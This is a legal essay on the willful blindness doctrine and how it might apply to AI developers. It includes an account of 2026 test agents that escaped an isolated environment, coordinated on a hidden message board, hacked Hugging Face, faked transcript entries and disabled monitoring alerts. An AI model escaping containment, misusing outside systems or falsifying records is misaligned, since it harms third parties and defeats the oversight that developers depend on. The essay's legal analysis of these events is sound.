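# Willful blindness and AI developers who avoid knowing what their systems do

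## What willful blindness means in law

Under the rule of willful blindness, courts treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. The rule developed in criminal law, where US federal prosecutors have used it against drug couriers, money launderers and people who defraud health insurers. In 2011 the US Supreme Court applied it to a civil patent dispute. A company that runs an AI system can usually log what the system does, but an employee who reads the logs may find conduct that the company will then have to stop or answer for. This raises the question of whether the law treats a company that chooses not to look as knowing what the logs contain.

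### The ladder of mental states

Many laws make liability depend on what a person was thinking at the time. Modern American criminal codes typically sort these mental states into four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The grades come from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted as a template for legislatures.

Suppose an insurer sells home policies through an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In its chats, the agent has been falsely assuring customers that the policy covers floods. The manager in charge acts with purpose if they want customers to be misled and set the agent up to mislead them. The manager acts with knowledge if they don't want this but have read the transcripts and leave the agent running because sales are good. The manager is reckless if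 they haven't read the transcripts but are aware of a substantial risk, for example because testers have warned that the agent garbles exclusions, and go ahead without a good reason. The manager is negligent if they never think of the problem, though a reasonable manager would have checked.

Now suppose a manager thinks the agent is very likely misstating the policy and tells the engineers to switch off the transcripts so that nobody can confirm it. This manager is willfully blind. The criminal law scholar Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, places that state of mind between recklessness and knowledge and calls it "recklessness plus". The manager is less sure of the facts than someone who knows them, but has a culpable reason for staying unsure. Where a statute requires knowledge, proof of willful blindness is enough.

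### From naval stores to a hidden compartment

The idea first appeared in England, in *Regina v. Sleep* (1861). Sleep, an ironmonger, had shipped a cask of copper, and some of the pieces bore the broad arrow, the mark of government naval stores. The jury found that he had reasonable means of learning about the mark, but not that he knew of it. The judges threw out his conviction, so it was not enough that he should have known, a standard lawyers now call constructive knowledge. But one judge observed that the jury had also not found that Sleep willfully abstained from learning, which left open the possibility of convicting someone who had.

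The American counterpart is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spurr v. United States*, decided in 1899. Spurr, the president of a Nashville bank, had certified four checks, totaling $95,641.95, for a firm of cotton dealers whose account was overdrawn. Certifying a check commits the bank to paying it, and willfully certifying one for an overdrawn account was a crime. Spurr said he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk every time and had believed what they told him. There was evidence that the cashier had been misreporting the account. The Supreme Court wrote that a jury may presume "evil design" if a bank officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the customer has the money. But it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not explained to the jury what a willful violation was. Lawyers trace the doctrine to *Sleep* and *Spurr*, although the defendants in both cases won their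 appeals.

Jewell lost in *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger calling himself Ray had approached Jewell and a friend in a Tijuana bar. Ray offered to sell them marijuana, then offered $100 to drive a car north across the border. The friend refused, but Jewell took the car, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the vehicle, but he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that the people at the border would find nothing either. He admitted seeing a void in the trunk but did not investigate it.

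The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Jewell was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance came solely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four.

The majority relied on the Model Penal Code, which provides that a person knows a fact if "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The drafters applied this definition only to existing facts, not to the future results of a person's conduct. It therefore covers what the insurer's agent has already told customers, but not what the agent will tell them after the next software update. The drafters gave no figure for "high". Simons argues that they must have meant more than 50 percent, because the Code requires awareness of only a "substantial" risk for recklessness.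 He also points out that courts often present this definition as a willful blindness test, which it is not, because it does not require the defendant to have avoided learning anything.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, objected in his *Jewell* dissent that the jury instruction mentioned neither high probability nor honest disbelief. Without the high-probability requirement, he wrote, the instruction could describe a child in Mexico who decides to carry home a gift-wrapped package from his mother without learning what is inside. Kennedy has largely prevailed on the wording of the instruction. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for trial judges, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now contains both elements and forbids a finding of knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

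### The copied fryer

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the modern statement of the test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had invented a home deep fryer with a cool outer surface and patented it in the United States in 1991. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer and subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it carried no U.S. patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell the design in the United States, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote in August 1997 that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started selling fryers to Sunbeam that month.

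SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Pentalpha heard about the suit in April and then sold the fryer to two more retailers. SEB then sued Pentalpha, partly for inducing its customers to infringe the patent. Inducement is a form of secondary liability, which is liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998.

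The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had found that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" of a patent, and had treated such disregard as a form of actual knowledge. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because it required only a known risk and "deliberate indifference" to that risk, not an active effort to avoid the truth. Under the Court's two-part test, defendants are willfully blind only if they personally believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The test excludes defendants who are merely reckless, meaning they know of a substantial and unjustified risk, and those who are negligent, meaning they should have known of such a risk but did not.

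Pentalpha still lost, by eight votes to one. As evidence of belief, the Court pointed to the copying, since a company that researches the market and then copies nearly every feature of a successful product presumably thinks the technology is valuable. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, was also a named inventor on many US patents and knew that goods made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. The most damaging evidence of avoidance was that Sham had not told the lawyer about SEB's fryer. The Court could not "fathom" any motive for this except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. Asked whether the lawyer would have done better had he known about the fryer, Sham replied only that a patent search is not an easy job.

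No jury applied this test to Pentalpha. The trial judge had given a different instruction, Pentalpha had not challenged it in the court of appeals, and the justices asked only whether a jury could have found willful blindness when the evidence was read in SEB's favor. The case is therefore a good example of evidence that is enough, but it gives little guidance on how much less would also be enough.

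It also left lower courts some room to interpret "deliberate actions". Simons recounts that the Seventh Circuit, which covers part of the Midwest, has accepted "purely psychological avoidance", in which the defendant decides not to ask. The same court has admitted that this decision is hard to distinguish from an ordinary lack of curiosity. For the insurer, switching the transcripts off would be an overt act, while never opening them could be purely psychological avoidance. Courts also differ over motive. The First and Eleventh Circuits appear to require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense later, which the Ninth Circuit does not. The English scholar Glanville Williams included that motive in his definition, which Robbins (1990) quotes in *The Ostrich Instruction*. The two-part test does not include it, although the justices gave Sham's motive much attention.

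### Why treat blindness as knowledge?

Courts give two justifications for the doctrine. The first is that people who know enough to avoid the proof "in effect" know already. The *Jewell* majority argued this from ordinary speech, in which people claim to know things they are not certain of. Kennedy, by then a justice, dissented alone in *Global-Tech* in 2011. He agreed that knowledge does not require certainty, and concluded that the doctrine was therefore unnecessary. A jury could perhaps infer from the copied fryer and the uninformed lawyer that Pentalpha actually knew. The *Jewell* majority had anticipated this argument. It wrote that many couriers can truthfully testify that they have no positive knowledge of their load, so without the doctrine a jury could convict them only by misjudging their honesty or disregarding the law.

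Anyone who gives that reply concedes that some of these people do not know. Husak and Callender (1994) illustrate this in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*. Smith and Jones each correctly believe, on the same thin evidence, that a gem is a diamond. Smith has no way to check. Jones has a ruby and knows that only diamonds scratch rubies, but he does not try the test because he does not want to find out. Jones therefore has no more evidence than Smith, so if Smith does not know, neither does Jones.

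In a second example from Husak and Callender, a stranger pays three tourists to carry three suitcases home and assures them that two are empty. Each tourist thinks his case is more likely than not harmless, yet Husak and Callender would still call the one caught with drugs willfully ignorant, so in their view willful blindness doesn't require belief in a high probability either. Under the two-part test, he would probably go free. They accept that many willfully blind defendants do know, because the facts that discouraged them from looking are often enough evidence for knowledge. But a jury can convict those defendants without any special doctrine. The "in effect" argument is therefore weakest for the defendants the doctrine is meant to catch.

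The other justification, which courts call the traditional one, is that the willfully blind are just as culpable as those who know. Kennedy held for 35 years that if Congress wrote "knowingly", judges may not substitute another state of mind because they find it equally bad. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, he also questioned the moral claim itself, asking whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client will lie on the stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He also argued that blame has no place in patent law, whose purpose is to promote invention. The majority answered in a footnote that it could not see why promoting invention would require protecting companies that encourage infringement and take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of it.

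Philosophers have mostly addressed the moral question of whether willfully blind people are as culpable as those who act knowingly. Yaffe (2018) defends the courts, arguing that a person who skips the inquiry shows exactly as much disregard for others as one who acts knowingly. According to Simons, Husak and Callender think the willfully blind are sometimes less culpable than knowing offenders and sometimes more, and would generally punish them less. Sarch's *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) rejects the broad claim of equal blame because it covers too many cases, and defends a narrower claim based on a duty to investigate reasonably. Sarch holds that, other things being equal, a less confident wrongdoer is less culpable, so a willfully blind person needs some additional fault to be as culpable as a knowing one. Failing in a duty to investigate can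 be that fault.

An example that Simons takes from Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) shows the difference this makes. A drug manufacturer declines to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would deny many patients an immediate benefit. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, and the company is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing that some patients will suffer severe harm. Sarch's version looks like the most defensible account of equal blame, because it supports condemning Jewell without condemning everyone who has a decent reason not to look. Under the law's two-part test, however, it does not matter whether the defendant had a duty to investigate or a good reason not to. Simons supports the doctrine in principle, but would have courts narrow it sharply or suspend it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately.

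### What the rule does not do

Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but not for a more demanding mental state such as intent. One of the charges against Jewell was possession with intent to distribute, and all thirteen Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the statute required that intent as well as knowledge. Kennedy doubted that willful blindness and intent were even compatible, since it is hard to explain how someone can intend to distribute a thing without knowing that he has it. A claim that depends on a company's intent therefore needs other proof of that intent.

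The rule also doesn't require anyone to investigate. Simons describes a 2015 case in which a man was paid to smuggle money into Mexico and never asked where it came from, which he had no need to know. The Seventh Circuit held that his failure to ask did not by itself make him deliberately ignorant of the drug operation behind the money. Likewise, a manager with no reason to suspect the insurer's AI agent can leave its transcripts unread for years without being willfully blind, though a misled customer may still have a claim in negligence. A duty to know, meaning a legal obligation to test, monitor or investigate even without suspicion, has to come from some other law.

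## How to judge whether an AI developer was willfully blind

To apply the two-part test to an AI company, an investigator has to name the fact that the company supposedly avoided, show that someone there believed it was highly probable, show that this person deliberately avoided confirming it, and attribute that person's state of mind to the company. Naming the fact and attributing the state of mind were easy in Jewell's case because he was one man with one car, but these steps can decide the outcome for a company with thousands of employees and millions of AI conversations.

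### Naming the fact

Any company with millions of users knows that some of them misuse its product, and courts have generally held that this knowledge alone does not make the company willfully blind. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), Tiffany sued eBay because sellers were using the site to sell counterfeit Tiffany silver. Tiffany's test purchases suggested that nearly three-quarters of the "Tiffany" silver on the site was fake. The trial judge found flaws in how the tests were done but accepted that a significant portion of the silver was counterfeit. eBay knew about the problem in general terms and took down listings when Tiffany reported them. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that eBay was liable only if it knew of particular counterfeit listings. The court added that a company that suspects counterfeiting may not look the other way to avoid learning which listings are fake,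 but it found that eBay had not done so.

The same court decided *Viacom v. YouTube* in 2012. YouTube relied on a copyright safe harbor, a rule that shields websites from liability if they meet certain conditions, such as removing infringing material they know about. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that such estimates were not enough on their own, because YouTube had to know of, or be willfully blind to, specific infringements. It thought a 2006 report, in which a YouTube founder named popular shows that were still on the site, might show such knowledge, and it sent the case back to the trial court. In 2013 the trial judge ruled for YouTube again, finding no willful blindness to the particular clips in the lawsuit.

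These rulings are generous to defendants. If three-quarters of the listings in a category are fake, a company that knows this arguably believes there is a high probability that any given listing is fake. But eBay could have acted on that belief only by removing the genuine silver too, which may be why the court required more specific knowledge.

How specific the fact must be depends on the claim, and these were trademark and copyright cases. Still, a developer that knows only that its AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions is in much the same position as eBay, but one that suspects the agents in this week's test of reaching the internet has something it can check and stop. Users can know even less about what an AI system is doing. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine someone who asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches further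 agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that such a general instruction is no evidence of specific knowledge or willful blindness.

### Showing that someone believed it

The best evidence of belief is usually a warning together with a reaction to it. The warning might be a security alert, a bad test result or a message from a worried engineer. The reaction matters because willful blindness depends on what people actually believed, not what the warning should have led them to believe. If an engineer reads an alert and writes "this is almost certainly real," that message is evidence that the engineer believed it, whereas an alert that nobody opened proves only that the company could have known.

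Even an alert that somebody read may not establish that misconduct was highly probable. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests, the agents misbehave in ten of them, and a monitor flags all ten along with 1% of the harmless runs. About 1,000 of its 1,010 or so alerts will be false, so an employee who reads one and thinks it is probably nothing will be right about 99% of the time. That employee may be careless not to check, but does not believe that misconduct is highly probable. Belief is easier to prove when separate warnings point to the same problem, or when a follow-up inquiry rules out the innocent explanations.

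### Showing deliberate avoidance

Canceling a scheduled test, switching off logs or telling staff not to put their concerns in writing can be deliberate avoidance. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, gives the example of a data scientist who notices signs of a serious side effect during a drug trial. A simple statistical test would settle the question, but her manager, who fears for the drug's approval, tells her to stick to the agreed analysis plan. The manager suspects the side effect and could check for it, but gives an order that prevents the check.

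Companies also have ordinary reasons for not collecting information, such as cost, security and privacy. Such a reason is not a defense in itself, but it is relevant to whether the company meant to stay ignorant or its ignorance was a side effect of some other purpose.

In *Aimster* (2003), the Seventh Circuit considered a file-sharing service that encrypted its users' exchanges. The operator argued that he therefore could not know which songs they were copying. The court treated his ignorance as willful blindness and upheld an order against the service. It acknowledged that privacy has social value and did not hold that offering encryption is suspicious in itself. But Aimster's online tutorial used the sharing of copyrighted music as its examples, and the service sold a monthly membership that made it easy to download the most popular songs, nearly all of them under copyright. The operator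 had every reason to believe that his users were infringing, and the encryption kept him from learning the details.

Zero data retention, an option some AI developers offer business customers, raises a similar question because the developer does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example buys its model from a developer that offers this option. It looks like ordinary privacy protection if the developer offers it to every business customer, introduced it before anyone complained, and still runs automatic safety checks during each conversation. It looks like avoidance if the developer hears from several policyholders that the insurer's agent is misdescribing flood coverage and moves that one account to zero retention the following week. A developer that had the policy all along and keeps it after suspicion arises is harder to judge.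 Because it has taken no new action, it probably would not count as willfully blind under a strict reading of the two-part test, though a court that accepts purely psychological avoidance might disagree.

Perrier proposes to make part of this inquiry numerical. The idea is to score each procedure a company could use to establish a fact, according to how quick and how reliable it is:

score = (1 + cost / reference time)⁻¹ × (1 − error)

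A procedure's score is (1 + t/T)⁻¹ × (1 − e), where t is the time the check takes, T is a reference time chosen for the context, and e is the procedure's overall error rate. If a check takes one hour, the reference time is 100 hours and the error rate is 5 percent, the score is (1 + 1/100)⁻¹ × 0.95, or about 0.94. If the check took 100 hours, the score would fall to 0.475. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold set for the legal context.

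This score measures how easily a company could find something out. Two insurers with the same searchable transcripts would both score 0.94 on whether their agents had misdescribed flood coverage, even if one had never suspected a problem and the other had forbidden its staff to search. The score also does not depend on how likely the fact is. A check with a 5 percent error rate earns 0.94 whether the agent has almost certainly misled customers or almost certainly has not, but willful blindness legally requires that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable. The score alone is therefore closer to a test of constructive knowledge, and to establish willful blindness, Perrier also requires evidence that the company chose not to run the check. The score can still help an investigator assess excuses, because a company that skipped a one-hour check will have difficulty arguing that it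 was too expensive.

### Whose state of mind is it?

A company has no mind of its own, so US federal courts generally treat it as knowing what an employee learns within the scope of the job. The simplest case of corporate willful blindness is therefore a single employee who suspects a fact and blocks the check that could confirm it, like the manager in the drug trial.

More often, several people each know part of the facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, as the law required. The customer made each withdrawal by handing a teller several checks for smaller amounts. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third employee the rest, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that companies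 divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability by doing so. But the crime also required willfulness, which the prosecution had to prove separately, for example by showing that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties.

Other courts have been wary of combining what different employees know and treating it as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a fraud case against a government contractor, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar jury instruction. It objected that a company could then be liable for fraud based on a loose form of constructive knowledge, even if no employee knew that a claim was false.

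That objection is even stronger for willful blindness. Suppose an engineer strongly suspects that an agent is misleading customers, and a finance manager who hasn't heard about this cancels the test that would have confirmed it, to save money. Combining the engineer's belief with the manager's cancellation would make the company willfully blind even though nobody in it was. The two-part test should therefore require at least one person who both held the belief and took part in the avoidance. Companies still couldn't escape the test by keeping their departments apart, because an executive who suspects trouble and tells the engineers to stop sending reports to senior management meets both parts alone.

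### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off some of the usual safeguards and put the agents in an environment meant to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the independent evaluator METR carried out with the research group Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

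California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other companies' resources. The state alleges this "based on information and belief", meaning it does not claim firsthand knowledge. Someone who misses a sign is at most negligent, but someone who ignores one may be reckless, or may know the fact if the sign was clear enough. Neither verb describes an effort to avoid finding out. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a nonprofit's separate lawsuit alleges actual knowledge, accusing OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control.

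OpenAI gave its own account in a technical report in August. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 responders traced a security tool's alert to agents in a hacking evaluation, which were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

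The answer depends largely on which fact the plaintiffs say OpenAI avoided learning. If they say it avoided learning that agents were reaching the internet without permission, they do not need willful blindness, because some employees knew this in May. If they say it avoided learning that agents were breaking into Hugging Face, nobody could have done so before July 11, because the break-in had not happened yet. The earlier signs were warnings of a risk, which points to recklessness instead. California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That supports general awareness, like eBay's awareness of counterfeits, but not knowledge of this attack.

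An earlier event, on May 26, is a more promising candidate for willful blindness. In unrelated research work, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's platform. By July this had already happened, and it involved an outside company. OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone noticed it at the time. If internal messages showed that an employee suspected it and decided not to check, the case would be much stronger.

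The evidence of avoidance is thin, since staff investigated on June 27 and again on July 5. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. Removing a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions makes those actions more likely, but it does not hide them. The monitoring gap is more relevant. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these evaluations. The version it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI might therefore score well on Perrier's metric, but the score would not show why nobody had extended the monitors to these tests. OpenAI says it had concentrated them on internal coding. An email rejecting the extension because of what the monitors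 might find would be evidence of avoidance, but no such email has become public.

OpenAI's account also shows why it matters whose knowledge is attributed to the company. A team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know it existed. Under the *Bank of New England* approach, by the time OpenAI restarted the evaluations, it knew all the facts that together showed agents had been communicating, getting out and taking over internal systems. That makes the restart look worse, but it does not make the separate decisions an attempt to stay ignorant.

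METR investigated the agents, so its findings do not establish what OpenAI's staff believed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) excludes the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The evidence on the company's state of mind therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the events are presented. OpenAI conceded in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in the technical report it published the same day. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI also argues California is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. On the public evidence, negligence is plausible and recklessness is arguable, especially in the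 decisions to let the June run continue and to restart in July. Showing willful blindness would require evidence that has not yet emerged.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own past evaluation runs. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it found three incidents in which its models had reached the real systems of outside organizations. The earliest dated from April, and the organizations had not noticed. Anthropic had thus been ignorant for months, longer than OpenAI, but ignorance without suspicion is not willful blindness. Once OpenAI had published its account, every lab running similar tests had a reason to suspect similar incidents in its own. A lab that then strongly suspected a break-in and deleted its old test records rather than search them would be in a much worse position than one that had never thought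 to look.

### When the developer cannot look

In the cases so far, the developer could have found the answer by looking, but sometimes it can't. In a November 2026 lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes their most advanced systems as "black boxes" that the companies do not fully understand. That description partly undermines an argument for willful blindness. A developer that cannot tell whether its model has a hidden tendency to deceive people may have no firm belief either way. If it strongly suspects such a tendency but no available test could confirm it, it has no test to avoid. It is then like Smith, who could not check his diamond, rather than Jones, who had a ruby to check with and didn't use it.

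This defense is limited, because a developer that cannot interpret the inside of a model can still read what the model writes and check what it does. The insurer can discover that its agent is misdescribing flood coverage without understanding neural networks. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents wrote out their reasoning in ordinary words, including doubts about whether they were authorized to proceed.

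Such records are not always reliable. METR found that agents had planted false entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the fakes it saw were small in scale. Boone reports that California's complaint also cites two disclosures by OpenAI. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer may therefore monitor diligently and still be genuinely ignorant of serious misconduct.

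A developer that publishes such findings knows that its monitoring has limits and can no longer treat a clean result as strong reassurance. But it can know that a monitor might miss a problem without believing that the problem is probably there. The findings are evidence that the developer was aware of a risk, so they support a claim of recklessness better than one of willful blindness.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that knowingly builds a system nobody can properly inspect. When the developer chooses the design, the system has not yet done anything, so there is no misconduct to avoid learning about. The developer is reckless if it is aware of a substantial risk and releases the system without a good enough reason. If no inspectable design would work and the developer keeps the system away from anything it could seriously damage, the developer may be neither reckless nor willfully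 blind.

A developer is willfully blind when it already suspects particular misconduct and makes the system harder to inspect so that it won't have to find out. Suppose its monitors keep flagging an agent's written reasoning for signs of fraud, and the developer retrains the agent to stop writing its reasoning down. If it did so because shorter outputs are cheaper, it may still be reckless, given the fraud warnings. If it did so to stop the warnings before anyone could confirm them, it is willfully blind, as Aimster was when it used encryption to avoid knowing what its users were copying.

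## Which legal claims the finding can support

How much a finding of willful blindness helps a plaintiff depends on what the claim requires the developer to have known.

| Claim | Role of knowledge | What willful blindness can add |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone else's wrong | Required, together with substantial assistance | The knowledge, but not the assistance |
| Copyright infringement by users | Not enough without inducement or a service tailored to infringement | Very little |
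| Copyright infringement by the developer itself | Not needed for liability | Higher maximum damages |
| Hacking by an AI agent | Usually not enough, because access must be intentional | Perhaps knowledge that access was unauthorized, but not the intent |
| Negligence, product liability, unfair competition and many nuisance claims | Usually not needed | Evidence of fault, and sometimes punitive damages or larger penalties |

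### Helping a user commit a wrong

On New Year's Day 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a US law that imposes liability on anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their sites to recruit and raise money, but had failed to remove the group and had recommended its posts to other users.

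In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, reading the law to cover only people who consciously and culpably take part in someone else's wrong. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. These plaintiffs had little of either. The companies knew that the Islamic State was among their billions of users, but the plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had ever used their sites, and the recommendation algorithms handled the group's posts like anyone else's. The plaintiffs were left with the companies' failure to remove the group, and the Court noted that the law rarely imposes liability for inaction unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.

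The Court applied the same reasoning to gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico accused American manufacturers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The justices, again unanimous, accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers were breaking the law. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with, and their failure to police the dealers was again inaction rather than aid. The Court contrasted the case with *Direct Sales* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than a lawful practice could use and encouraged his bulk orders with discounts.

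Suppose a customer uses an AI model to write fraudulent emails. The model's provider knows that some customers do this, but after *Taamneh* that general awareness will not make it liable. Now suppose its security team strongly suspects this particular customer, and a manager stops the review so that the company can keep the account. A court can treat the manager's willful blindness as knowledge of this customer's fraud. The plaintiff must still prove substantial assistance, and the provider will argue that it gave the customer the same service as everyone else. That argument is weaker than Twitter's was, because the model wrote the emails, while Twitter only carried other people's posts. It would be even weaker if the provider's engineers had tuned the model for this customer, which would be more like the discounts on morphine.

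The lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may show how courts treat such arguments. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the families who sued first, in April, accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. According to one of those complaints, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning." The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities.

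Thirty more complaints followed in September, alleging that the executives in charge of public relations had overruled the safety team. OpenAI denies this and says the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police. It closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

If the plaintiffs are right about June 2025, they don't need willful blindness to show what OpenAI knew then. But the knowledge and the assistance came at different times. OpenAI ended Van Rootselaar's access once the reviewers had seen the threat. Not calling the police is inaction, like Twitter's failure to remove Islamic State accounts. OpenAI says it did not know she was back while she was using the second account. Willful blindness could stand in for that knowledge if someone at OpenAI strongly suspected that she had returned, perhaps because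 a system had linked the two accounts, and decided not to check. The September complaints focus on the June decision instead.

The plaintiffs also need to show what ChatGPT contributed. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, says in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) that "the chatbot is helping plan murders". *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits then pending. The company argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn anyone. A judge has since ordered the release of the shooter's chats (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). That order does not settle whether the claims can go ahead, but the chats should show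 how much ChatGPT helped.

*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpret federal statutes, so they do not bind a court that applies California's own law on aiding and abetting. That may not help the plaintiffs much, because California courts have generally required actual knowledge of the specific wrong, and the federal cases do not oblige them to accept willful blindness instead.

### Copyright

A developer can face a copyright claim over what its users copy or over what it copied itself to train its models. The developer's knowledge affects the two claims very differently.

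The leading case on liability for what users do is *Cox v. Sony* (2026). Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, because some subscribers were sharing music illegally. According to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*, a firm working for the labels sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices over roughly two years, and Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that time. According to Stohr (2026), in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, a jury awarded the labels $1 billion in 2019, almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement.

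In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding too. It held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and Cox had done neither.

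Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the facts did not show the necessary intent. But she wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). She would have kept other grounds for liability, including the older test of whether a defendant materially contributed to the infringement. Knowledge mattered a great deal under that test and matters much less under the majority's rule.

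After *Cox*, willful blindness is nearly useless against a developer whose users infringe. Suppose people use an image generator to make pictures of a cartoon character, and the developer avoids finding out who they are. Even knowing every name would not make the developer liable. The plaintiff would need something like an advertisement inviting users to copy the character. The file-sharing service Aimster might still lose today, but because of its tutorial rather than its encryption. A plaintiff could also argue that the developer itself makes the infringing picture when its model generates it. *Cox*, which concerns liability for copying by others, does not govern that argument.

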